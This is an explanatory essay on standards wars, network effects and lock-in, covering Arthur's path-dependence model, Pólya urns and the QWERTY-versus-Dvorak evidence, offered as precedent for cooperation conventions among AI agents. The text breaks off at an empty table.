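# Standards wars, network effects and lock-in as precedents for AI cooperation protocols

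## Standards, network effects and cooperation protocols

A standard is a shared specification that lets separately made products or agents work together. For example, a bolt from one factory fits a nut from another because both makers follow the same thread size. Standards can come from a formal body or from common use. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, also treat the internet's communication protocols as standards.

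Incompatible standards sometimes compete for the same users, and the result can last for decades. Economists and historians often cite the same few cases: the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, the VHS video cassette, alternating current, and TCP/IP, the pair of protocols underneath the internet. Many writers argue from these cases that an early lead can decide which standard wins and then keep a poor one in place. Others doubt that there is even one good example of this happening.

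The dispute now extends to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to act on someone's behalf. These agents have begun to deal with agents from other developers, and they need shared conventions to communicate, bargain and make commitments to one another. A poor convention that spreads early might be very hard to replace, or it might give way as soon as something better appears. The old cases offer evidence about which is more likely, but interpreting them requires some economic vocabulary.

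### The economics of a shared standard

A standard has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make products for it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguished direct network effects from indirect ones. The telephone has a direct effect because each household that joins gives the others one more to call. With personal computers the effect is indirect. A larger number of owners attracts more software, which benefits a buyer who doesn't want to contact other owners at all.

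Compatible products from different firms can share one network. A record plays on any make of stereo, so the supply of records does not depend on how many people own one particular make. When products are incompatible, each one's network is limited to its own users. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise overall welfare, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

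The installed base of a standard is the users, equipment and skills already committed to it, such as a country's wall sockets and the appliances whose plugs fit them. A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move to another standard. For example, someone who changes to a different make of phone may have to buy apps again and learn new menus. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) distinguishes switching costs from network effects, which people often confuse. Switching costs arise because a user wants her own purchases to work with one another over time, while network effects arise because she wants to be compatible with other people.

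A converter lets users of different standards work together, as a travel adapter does for a foreign socket. Where no converter exists and the network effect is strong, rival technologies may fight a standards war. *Waging a Standards War*, a chapter of Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's book *Information Rules*, applies the term to two new incompatible technologies that compete to become the common standard. Such wars can end in a truce, a lasting duopoly or the defeat of one side. In the war over high-definition video discs, for example, Sony put a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console to gain users for that format over the rival HD-DVD. Sony was acting as a sponsor, a firm or body that controls a standard and can profit from paying for its adoption.

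### A coordination game with a trap in it

A simple game shows how these forces could keep people on a worse standard. Suppose everyone in a large population uses either standard A or standard B, and each deals with one other user chosen at random. Two users of A earn 3 each, two users of B earn 5 each, and a mismatched pair earn 1 each.

If a share p of the population uses A, a user of A meets another A user with probability p and gets 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average. A user of B gets 5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p on average. B is better for an individual only when 5 − 4p > 1 + 2p, which means p < 2/3.

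| Share on A | A user earns | B user earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 (a lone user) | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.66 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 (a lone user) | 5 | 5 |

When nine in ten users are on A, a person who knows that B is better still earns twice as much by staying with A, even though everyone would earn 5 if all used B. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that no user would gain by switching alone, whether or not all would gain by switching together. Universal use of B would also be lock-in, but it would be harmless. The worrying case is excess inertia, where users don't move to a new standard even though they would gain as a whole.

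A gradual move from A to B is also difficult because the average payoff (last column) falls from 3 to a low of 2.33, exactly at the threshold, before it starts to climb. A partial migration that stalls therefore leaves people worse off than no migration. Once the share on A drops below 2/3, each departure makes the next more attractive, and the population moves quickly to B, a process called tipping.

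Even without a switching cost, the users of A would not change, because they would gain by moving together but not by moving individually. Farrell and Klemperer call this coordination on the wrong equilibrium, an equilibrium being a state that nobody gains by leaving on their own. A switching cost makes moving less likely. If the cost is 1, a user of A will not move until p falls below 1/2, instead of 2/3. A converter makes moving more likely. With no switching cost, a converter that raises the earnings of a mismatched pair from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 2/3 to 3/4, and if it raises them to 3, nobody loses by moving first.

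The game does not prove that bad standards persist, because its users all want the same thing and a credible announcement that everybody will move on Monday would be enough to make them switch. Farrell and Simcoe list four routes to compatibility: a standards war, negotiation in a standards body, following an influential leader, and converters. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis stressed, as Farrell and Klemperer report, that unclaimed joint gains create an opening for an entrepreneur. In the game, an owner of B could compensate the first third of users for their losses and recover the money later from a population that earns 5 instead of 3.

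Real users seldom agree so completely. In Farrell and Simcoe's version of the game, each player prefers a common standard to none but earns more if its own design is chosen. A firm may earn more because it holds patents on the design or has a head start in building it. Almost any method of coordination works when this extra gain is small, but when it is large, players push hard for their own designs and talks can delay agreement.

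### Why agents from different developers need conventions

Communication is a coordination game, because a signal is useful only if both sides interpret it the same way. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) begins with the easiest case, two agents with identical interests and no limit on what they can send. Even these agents need common ground, the background knowledge that each assumes the other has, because without any, every signal would be meaningless.

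*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when they have made no prior agreement. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal for free with a light bulb, or she can give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also quit for a small sum. The light would work perfectly if both players knew the code, but "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes. Two strangers therefore do best if Alice removes the wall, which guarantees them 5.

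Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but used "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on means dog" as the natural convention, so the pair failed to coordinate. Gemini coordinated with copies of itself because it chose the same code each time, so a developer who tested an agent only against its own copies would have missed this failure.

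These two models are no longer the newest, but more capable models have not reliably solved the problem. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. The small model Qwen3-14B played the game correctly in its original wording, but did much worse when the researchers changed only the names of the signals. Shared written principles of coordination did help. When Hayler and colleagues gave the same principles to all the agents, the agents consistently took the certain 5.

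Models do better where one option stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A player succeeds by giving the same answer as a stranger, and people often do this by choosing focal points, the options that seem salient to everyone. Across more than 20 models, the models often coordinated as well as people did, or better. The seven open-weight models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where subtle cultural cues mattered more. When instructed to choose the most culturally relevant answer, they matched people on those questions too.

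The two sets of results are compatible. Agents can coordinate without an agreement when there is a focal point, but the light bulb example has none. Many of the choices that separate agents have to match are similarly arbitrary, and agents can match them by following a published convention but not by good judgement alone.

### Three layers of convention

Message formats, rules for dividing gains, and conditional commitments are separate layers of convention, and a standard for one does little to standardize the others.

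Message formats specify how an agent describes its abilities, requests a task and reports an error. Agent protocols, which specify how AI agents exchange messages with tools, users or other agents, mostly standardize these formats. The best known are MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found them strong on transport and structure but much weaker on shared meaning. For example, an instruction to book a flight to Springfield arrives intact and in the right format, but most of the protocols give the receiving agent no standard way to ask which Springfield is meant.

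Rules for dividing gains matter once the agents' interests diverge. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players must choose the same option or get nothing. One option pays the first player 4 and the second player 1, and the other pays each of them 2. An agent that maximises the total payoff prefers the unequal option, 5 against 4. An agent that maximises the worse-off player's payoff prefers the equal one, 2 against 1. A third rule, which maximises the product of the two players' expected payoffs, favours a shared coin toss between the options, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, against 4 for either option by itself. Each rule is defensible, but if one developer builds in the first and another builds in the second, their agents choose differently and both get nothing.

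Stastny and colleagues then trained simple learning agents on a repeated version of this game and on a more elaborate one with coins on a grid. Separately trained agents cooperated slightly less well than agents trained together when they followed the same rule, and far less well when they followed different rules. Agents able to switch between rules recovered much of the loss, provided that both sides accepted at least one of the same rules. However, an agent that will accept either of two rules ends up with whichever one an inflexible counterpart uses. These agents were much simpler than today's language models, so the experiments are better evidence about the structure of the problem than about how often it now occurs.

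Conditional commitments address a different failure, in which the agents know what they should do together but cannot trust each other to do it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard illustration, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Promises alone don't help, because neither player has a reason to keep one. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a player who could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates would solve the dilemma, since the other player would then prefer to cooperate. Software may make such a commitment easier to check, as in a program game, where each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. But the other side still has to recognise the commitment, so the two need a shared form for expressing it.

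From here on, "cooperation protocol" means a convention by which agents reach and secure mutually beneficial outcomes, with rules for bargaining and conditional commitment. Most deployed agent protocols cover only message formats. A2A can carry a negotiation, but *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that its specification does not define negotiation, conflict resolution or consensus-seeking as such. A2A also does not settle whether an agent has the authority to bind anyone. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the participants need additional arrangements to establish authority between them.

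IBM's Agent Communication Protocol is a partial exception. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes it as having distinct message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. Agents can use these to bargain, but the protocol doesn't specify which offers they should accept. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no earlier work that verifies whether the negotiations agents conduct over MCP and A2A are strategically sound. Conventions for bargaining and commitment therefore seem to have little installed base so far, which is when choosing between them is least disruptive.

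### From the old cases to AI agents

Past cases of markets stuck with a poor standard would be evidence that a poor convention could trap AI agents as A traps its users, but economists disagree about whether there are any. Lewin (2001) reviews the debate in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. Paul David and Brian Arthur argued that small early accidents can commit a market to an inferior technology. Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the usual examples and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily documented a single one. The A/B game cannot settle the dispute, because it proves only that a trap is possible, and a game without a trap is just as easy to construct.

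Even a proven historical case of lock-in would not automatically apply to AI agents. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) argue in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that agent protocols have network effects much like those of the internet's protocols, but they call the comparison imperfect. Publicly funded researchers developed the internet's protocols over decades, while companies developed the agent protocols in months. Comparing a historical case with AI agents therefore requires identifying which features produced any lock-in and whether AI agents share them. The features to examine are how strong the network effect was, how difficult or expensive it was to switch, whether a converter existed, who sponsored each side, and whether users could arrange to move together.

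## How early adoption can decide which standard wins

The game with standards A and B explains why a population may stay on a worse standard, but not how it got there. The usual explanation is path dependence, which means that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, published in the *Economic Journal* in 1989, shows how this could happen even if every buyer chooses sensibly. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand, and most of the dispute is about the model's assumptions.

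### What path dependence means

People often use "path dependence" to mean only that history matters, which is a much weaker claim. For example, a factory may keep running an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since the effect lasts only as long as the machine.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes processes in which the past affects the next event from those in which it affects the long-run pattern. In one of his examples, an urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the opposite colour. Each draw changes the odds of the next one, but the share of each colour always approaches one half, whatever the early draws were.

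Paul David's account of the QWERTY keyboard made path dependence famous among economists. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines a path-dependent process as one whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history. This excludes ergodic processes, in which the influence of the past eventually fades. A market that can end in only one place is not path-dependent, however random the route. Efficiency is not part of the definition. For example, drivers on an island might settle on the left or the right side of the road by accident, and either would serve them equally well.

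Path dependence also differs from sensitivity to initial conditions, the property of chaotic systems that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis used to describe it. David and Page both reject the comparison. In a chaotic system, a fixed rule that involves no chance magnifies tiny differences in the starting point. A path-dependent process can start from the same point every time and still reach different outcomes because of chance events along the way. A chaotic system is also harder to forecast further ahead, whereas a market becomes easier to forecast once it has locked in.

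### Arthur's model step by step

Alfred Marshall had noticed by 1890 that if several competing firms all become stronger as they grow, the market goes to whichever gets a good start. Supply and demand alone aren't enough to predict which firm that will be. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur recalls solving this problem by treating the growth of the market as a series of random events. Over six years, four leading journals rejected his paper on this approach.

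Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the paper, imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, so nobody can wait. Each buyer takes whichever technology is better for them at that moment and keeps it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract buyers. Half of the buyers, the R type, naturally prefer A, the other half, the S type, prefer B, and the two types arrive in random order.

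If m earlier buyers have chosen A and n have chosen B, the payoffs in Puffert's version of the example are:

| | Choosing A pays | Choosing B pays |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | 10 + 0.1m | 8 + 0.1n |
| S buyer | 8 + 0.1m | 10 + 0.1n |

Buyers value their preferred technology at 2 more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. If A has m earlier adopters and B has n, an S buyer chooses A over B when 8 + 0.1m > 10 + 0.1n, which means when m − n > 2/0.1 = 20. In general, the threshold is the value of the preference divided by the gain from each earlier adopter. By the same calculation, an R buyer chooses B over A when B leads by more than 20 adopters.

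While neither technology leads by more than 20 buyers, each R buyer adds one to A's lead and each S buyer subtracts one. The next buyer is equally likely to be either type, so A's lead follows a random walk, moving up or down by one as if on the toss of a fair coin. Once A leads by more than 20, S buyers choose it too, and its lead can only grow. Likewise, once B leads by more than 20, R buyers choose B too. These thresholds are called absorbing barriers because the walk never crosses back over them. A random walk between two such barriers eventually reaches one of them, so one technology ends up with all the new buyers.

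The order in which buyers arrive can decide which technology wins, even if the buyers and their tastes stay the same. Suppose that 21 R buyers and 21 S buyers enter the market. If the R buyers all come first, A leads by 21 when the first S buyer arrives, and all 42 buyers choose A. If the S buyers all come first, all 42 choose B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets 21 buyers.

A's present lead, x, also determines its chance of winning. Because the coin is fair, the average final lead across many such markets equals x. If A wins with probability p, then 20p − 20(1 − p) = x, so p = (x + 20)/40. A's chance is 50% at the start, 55% with a lead of 2 and 75% with a lead of 10.

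On average, 400 buyers arrive before either technology leads by 20. The winner then has 210 adopters and the loser 190, so the market still looks almost evenly divided when the outcome is settled. At a lead of 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would still persuade the next S buyer to choose B. Once A has 500 adopters and B has 190, an S buyer would get a benefit of 58 from A and 29 from B, so the subsidy would have to exceed 29.

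Chance matters much less when one type of buyer is more common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model as a gambling problem, shows that with barriers at a lead of 20, A wins from a level start with probability 1/(1 + (s/r)²⁰), where r and s are the shares of R and S buyers. If 51% of buyers are of the R type, A wins 69% of the time, and if 55% are, it wins 98% of the time. Chance matters more when the network effect is stronger. If each earlier adopter adds 0.4 instead of 0.1, the barriers fall to a lead of 5, and A wins only 73% of the time with a 55% majority of R buyers. The claim that chance decided a standard is therefore most plausible where buyers were almost evenly split or the network effect was strong from the beginning.

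### How the worse technology can win

In this first example neither technology is better for everyone, so the victory of one disappoints some buyers without being a mistake. Arthur used a second example to show that a market can make the wrong choice. All buyers are now alike, and the payoffs are as follows:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
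| A pays | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| B pays | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first buyer would get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. The second would get 10.1 from A but still 4 from B, because nobody has adopted B. Each purchase of A widens the gap. After 90 purchases, A offers 19 and B still offers 4, though B would have offered 31 if all 90 buyers had chosen it. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, a hundred buyers of A get 1,495 in total, whereas a hundred buyers of B would have got 1,885. Each buyer took the better offer, but the total is lower because early buyers had no reason to consider how adopting B would have improved it for later ones.

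Neither of Arthur's examples matches the popular story, in which an accident locks in a poor standard. In the first, chance decides the winner, but the winner is not clearly worse. In the second, the worse option, A, wins every time, so chance plays no part.

### Urns that settle and urns that tip

One standard need not take over, even when popularity attracts more adopters. The Pólya urn, the classic mathematical model of reinforcement, shows this. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes red more likely, yet neither colour takes over. The share of red settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

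The reason is that each colour's chance of being drawn equals its present share. With six red balls and four blue, red has a 60% chance of rising to 7/11 and a 40% chance of falling to 6/11, so its expected share stays at 60%. Each new ball shifts the share by less as the urn fills, so the share settles wherever the early draws have taken it. Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller (2024), in *Path Dependence*, simulated 500 such urns for 200 steps each, and the leading colour finished with about 75% of the balls on average. In a market that works like this urn, an early lead usually lasts, but the rival survives.

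Suppose the chance of drawing a colour from an urn is proportional to a weight W(x), where x is the number of balls of that colour. For every draw to end up the same colour, W(x) must grow faster than x. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the exact condition, which follows from a construction by Herman Rubin: if the infinite sum 1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + 1/W(3) + … is finite, then from some point on every draw is of the same colour. The sum is finite for W(x) = x² but infinite for the Pólya urn, where W(x) = x.

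| Weight of a colour with x balls | Chance of red next, with 6 red and 4 blue | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 55% | equal shares |
| x (Pólya) | 60% | shares settle at a random level |
| x² | 69% | one colour takes over |

Page would not call the Pólya urn path-dependent, because its next draw depends on how many balls of each colour it holds, not on the order in which they arrived. It is path-dependent under David's definition, since chance draws determine the long-run share of each colour. Although this disagreement is about terminology, it matters in practice because a historian who finds that an early lead lasted has not yet shown that the market was bound to tip.

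### When returns stop rising

Arthur also followed the R and S buyers through two kinds of market without increasing returns, and in both, early accidents average out. If popularity has no effect on payoffs, R buyers always choose A and S buyers always choose B. The lead still wanders, but after 10,000 buyers it is typically about 100, which leaves the shares within about half a percentage point of equality. If popularity lowers payoffs, as it does for hydroelectric power once engineers have used the best dam sites, buyers turn away from whichever technology gets too far ahead, so the barriers reflect the walk instead of absorbing it.

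Many technologies probably fall in between, with returns that rise for a while and then level off. Arthur observed that two technologies can share a market in that case. In the first example, suppose that each technology stops improving after its first 15 adopters. Popularity can then add at most 1.5 to a payoff, which is less than a preference worth 2, so nobody ever switches. If improvement stops after 100 adopters instead, A can still shut B out, but only by getting more than 20 ahead before B has 80 adopters. After that, the difference in popularity is never worth more than 2. A lead of 20 takes 400 buyers on average to develop, so most of these markets would end up shared.

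Rivals also stay in use when buyers' needs differ strongly, because those differences push the barriers further apart. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, where manufacturers used both ring and mule machines until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could spin a wider range of cotton, and not all manufacturers could get the same grades.

### Do real markets have these payoffs?

Arthur's second example depends on A starting well ahead, B improving much faster, and enough buyers arriving for B's later advantage to outweigh A's early lead. With 60 buyers or fewer, A gives the larger total and is the right choice. If B's first adopter received 11 instead of 4, everyone would choose B.

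The second example is also hard to combine with the luck of the first. Suppose that in the first example each earlier adopter of B adds 0.3 to its payoff instead of 0.1. If adoption is even, R buyers then start choosing B as soon as each technology has 11 adopters, and A almost never wins. Chance rarely locks in the worse technology unless the better one also has a poor start. A reader commenting on Klein (2007), *Paul David on Path Dependence*, a critical blog post, complains more generally that models of this kind need very specific conditions and that nobody checks whether the historical cases meet them.

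Page adds that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. If all the competitors have increasing returns but one has much larger returns than the rest, that one wins every time. He thinks this happened with cars. Petrol, steam and electric cars all benefited from growth, but petrol was easy to carry to farms in a mostly rural country, and Page expects it would win almost every time if history ran again. Arthur had argued that petrol gained a small, temporary lead between 1896 and 1898, and that steam might have proved better with equal development. Page's point about portable fuel counts against electric cars but hardly against steam cars, which also carried liquid fuel. Neither author estimates how each technology's payoff rose with adoption, and the model can't settle the question without those estimates.

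### Buyers who look ahead

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis objected that the buyers in Arthur's model look only at the current offer. They considered two ways to read his second table.

On one reading of the table, all users of a technology earn the same amount, which rises as others join. This fits most standards, because they have network effects. If buyers know the table and expect more than 30 adopters, they can all choose B from the start, and none then has a reason to choose A instead. But even for buyers who know the table, A is the better choice if each expects the others to choose it, as in the A/B game. Arthur noted that expectations about which standard will prevail can be self-fulfilling even if they have little basis.

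On the other reading, Arthur's own, each buyer's payoff is fixed at purchase, as it is for pioneers who bear the cost of making a technology work. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that informed buyers would then prefer to let others go first, so the payoffs in the table give no one a reason to adopt early. Arthur had ruled out waiting by assuming that his buyers need a working machine at once. That assumption is reasonable for a firm whose only engine has failed, but much less so for one that can keep its old equipment for another year.

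The more general reply is that early buyers seldom know the payoffs. Puffert reports that Kenneth Arrow wrote that Arthur's approach applies where people form expectations from limited information, and David had argued in 1987 that lock-in may come before anyone knows what the alternatives will eventually be worth. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this happens but do not call it a market failure, because nobody at the time could have done better. They reserve that term for the third of their three degrees of path dependence, in which people could have avoided the loss. Klein asks why a loss should matter if nobody could foresee it and nobody can now undo it at a profit. David answers that people still live with the loss, often through years of patches and workarounds, and that some of it may have been avoidable before the choice was made. The reply is persuasive as advice to people who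 have yet to choose a standard, but it means accepting that many lasting regrets are not evidence of irrational markets.

### Sponsors who could pay for the better technology

Even if buyers are short-sighted, an owner of B might not be, and could pay the first adopters to choose it, as in the A/B game. Liebowitz and Margolis compared such an owner to a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district and then raises the rent when others want to join them.

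Arthur's table shows how little it could cost the owner of B to subsidize early buyers. A offers a payoff of 10 as long as nobody has adopted it. B offers its first buyer only 4, so its owner must add 6. The second buyer needs 5.7, and the subsidy keeps shrinking until B offers 10 without one, after 20 adoptions. The subsidies total 63. The owner would recover that by the 41st sale if it charged later buyers the full amount by which B beats A.

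This is consistent with Arthur's model, which he explicitly limited to technologies that are open to everyone and that nobody can price, but it narrows the range of cases to which the model applies. His result is most secure for open standards, which may have no owner to collect the later gains. If B has an owner, A may also have one who can offer subsidies, although Liebowitz and Margolis argue that B's owner can afford to spend more because B creates more value.

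The owner must also recognise B's promise in time. If A already has 100 adopters, B has to match a payoff of 20 instead of 10. The subsidies then come to about 435, nearly seven times as much, and the owner needs about 108 sales to recover them. The owner can still rescue B, but only if the market is larger and the owner is confident enough to bear heavy losses on a technology that almost nobody uses.

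## QWERTY and the test for an inferior standard

Arthur invented the payoffs in his examples, so they prove only that a market could settle on the worse of two technologies. The real case economists cite most often is the typewriter keyboard. The letters on an English keyboard have stayed in almost the same places since the 1870s, although August Dvorak and his brother-in-law William Dealey patented a layout in 1936 that its supporters believed was much faster. Whether the world is stuck with a bad keyboard depends on how much faster the rival layout was, what a change would have cost and who could have organised it.

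### How QWERTY spread

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built a primitive writing machine in the 1860s. Each key swung a metal typebar against the underside of the paper. Typebars tended to jam when struck in quick succession, and because the printing point was out of sight, a jam could print the same letter repeatedly before anyone noticed. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, and rearranged its alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the jams. E. Remington and Sons, the arms maker, acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved R into the top row, which let a salesman impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER from that row alone.

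The machine sold badly at first. It cost $125 during an economic slump, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Sales then grew quickly, and so did the number of rival designs. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters had no typebars to jam, and their "Ideal" keyboard put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words. Even so, by the middle of the 1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY, and over the next decade the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it as an option.

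David's explanation starts from touch typing, in which the typist memorises the positions of the keys. It appeared late in the 1880s and, according to David, typists developed it on Remington's layout from the beginning. This gave the market three features that together produced lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter is worth more to an office if typists know its layout, and a typist's skill is worth more if offices own matching machines.
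- Economies of scale: each additional QWERTY machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn, and each additional QWERTY typist made it a better layout to buy. These are the increasing returns of Arthur's model, which David cites.
- Quasi-irreversible investment: a trained typist could not cheaply learn a second layout. Manufacturers, on the other hand, found it cheaper and cheaper to change the layout of their machines, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

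Employers could have paid to retrain their typists, but a typist could then take the new skill to another firm. David notes that the wartime US Navy, not an ordinary employer, tried retraining typists on Dvorak's layout. According to the Navy's results, the retraining would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. David concluded that the market had standardised too early on "the wrong system", but added that one story could not establish how often this happens.

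### Three degrees of path dependence

A standard can be wrong in more than one sense. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence by how much harm the early choice does and whether anyone could have prevented it.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. QWERTY would be an example if the Ideal keyboard had been no better and typists had only needed to agree on one.

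In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice later but could not have known better when they made it. The typewriter makers of the 1890s could not have chosen Dvorak's layout, because it did not exist.

In third-degree path dependence, the error was avoidable or is still worth correcting. Someone knew, or could have found out, that another path was better, but people did not make a feasible arrangement that would have brought a net gain. Liebowitz and Margolis call this kind of error remediable.

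An error is a market failure only if it is remediable, because only then do people miss a gain they could have had. Suppose a new layout is worth $100 to each of a million typists and retraining costs $150 each. The new layout is better, but staying with the old one is the right decision. If retraining costs $60 each, staying wastes $40 million, unless organising the move would cost more than that. Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of organising, which makes their test hard to meet.

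The Navy's figure would easily pass the test. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, employers with large typing pools were ignoring an investment that returned more than 2,000% a year. The argument that QWERTY is a market failure therefore depends heavily on the typing experiments.

### The Navy's experiment and Strong's

Liebowitz and Margolis searched several major libraries for the Navy's 1944 report before finding a copy at Dvorak International. They described it in *Typing Errors* (1996), a short version of their research published in Reason. The Navy report names no authors, but Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, wrote that Dvorak had conducted the experiment. Dvorak owned the patent on the keyboard and was then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies.

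The Navy retrained 14 typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at 32 words per minute on their old keyboards and reached 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. A second group of 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from 29 words per minute.

The comparison has several flaws. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group. The Dvorak typists had above-average dexterity but typed well below the Navy's standard of competence, so they probably had room to improve on any keyboard. The report gives no such scores for the QWERTY group and no information about who trained them or whether their machines were also newly overhauled.

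The Navy also measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists because three of the QWERTY typists had initially scored zero. Averaging the early tests raised the QWERTY group's starting speed, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut the measured gain by almost half. Without that averaging, the QWERTY gain would have been closer to 50% than to 28%. That is still less than the Dvorak group's 75%, but the groups may have differed from the start, so the remaining gap is weak evidence for the Dvorak keyboard.

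The Navy seems to have reached its ten-day figure by crediting Dvorak's layout with the whole improvement. A typist who gives up 83 hours of work at 32 words per minute to retrain needs about 111 hours of typing 24 words per minute faster to make up the lost output, or 14 eight-hour days. This is close to the Navy's figure, but it leaves out what the same typists might have gained from 83 hours of practice on QWERTY.

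Strong ran a more careful trial in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government. Ten government typists first retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then kept practising on Dvorak while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill began extra training on their own keyboard, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never recover its cost and advised the government to give its typists more QWERTY training instead.

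Strong's comparison was closer than the Navy's to the decision an employer faces, but each group had only ten people. The Dvorak typists had already trained for more than 100 hours when the second phase began, whereas the QWERTY typists were just starting their training and may have had easier gains left to make. Everyone in the trial already knew QWERTY, so the results could not show which layout a beginner should learn.

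Smaller studies found retraining times similar to Strong's. After 104 hours of training on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6% faster than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had reached at most 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither study had a comparison group that got the same amount of extra practice on QWERTY.

### How much faster is Dvorak?

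Researchers can also estimate the speed of a layout without retraining typists. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, ran a computer simulation of a skilled typist's hands and fingers on several layouts. Dvorak was 5.4% faster than QWERTY. They also reported two estimates that other researchers made from measured times between keystrokes. Dvorak's advantage was 2.6% in one and at most 11% in the other.

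These gains are small considering how different the layouts are. In the simulation, 67% of letter and punctuation strokes were on the home row with Dvorak, compared with 32% with QWERTY. However, typists are also faster when successive letters fall to different hands, since one hand can move into position while the other strikes. Norman and Fisher found that QWERTY does well on this measure because it tends to place successive letters far apart.

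West's *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited* measured the difference directly. Eight experienced QWERTY typists, with speeds from 45 to 81 words per minute, typed common pairs of letters on both keyboards and were 4.0% faster on Dvorak. Testing the same people on both keyboards avoids the problem of comparing different typists, but typing pairs of letters is not the same as typing whole documents. Hisao Yamada's 1980 review gave much higher estimates of the gain from Dvorak, at 15% to 20% for short copying tests and 25% to 50% for routine office work. Neither the simulations nor West's measurements support gains of that size.

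The immediate loss of speed from changing keyboards is much easier to detect. In *Analysis of Alternative Keyboards Using Learning Curves*, Anderson, Mirka and colleagues (2009) asked 16 people to type the same short passage repeatedly. The participants took 40 seconds on average with QWERTY and 181 seconds on their fifth attempt with Dvorak. Each time the number of attempts doubled, their time on Dvorak fell by about a fifth.

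A typist who gives up R hours of work to retrain, and then types faster by a fraction g, makes up the lost work after R/g hours of typing. The table uses 100 hours of retraining, in line with the trials.

| Gain in speed | Typing needed to recover 100 hours | Time, at 1,000 hours of typing a year |
|---|---|---|
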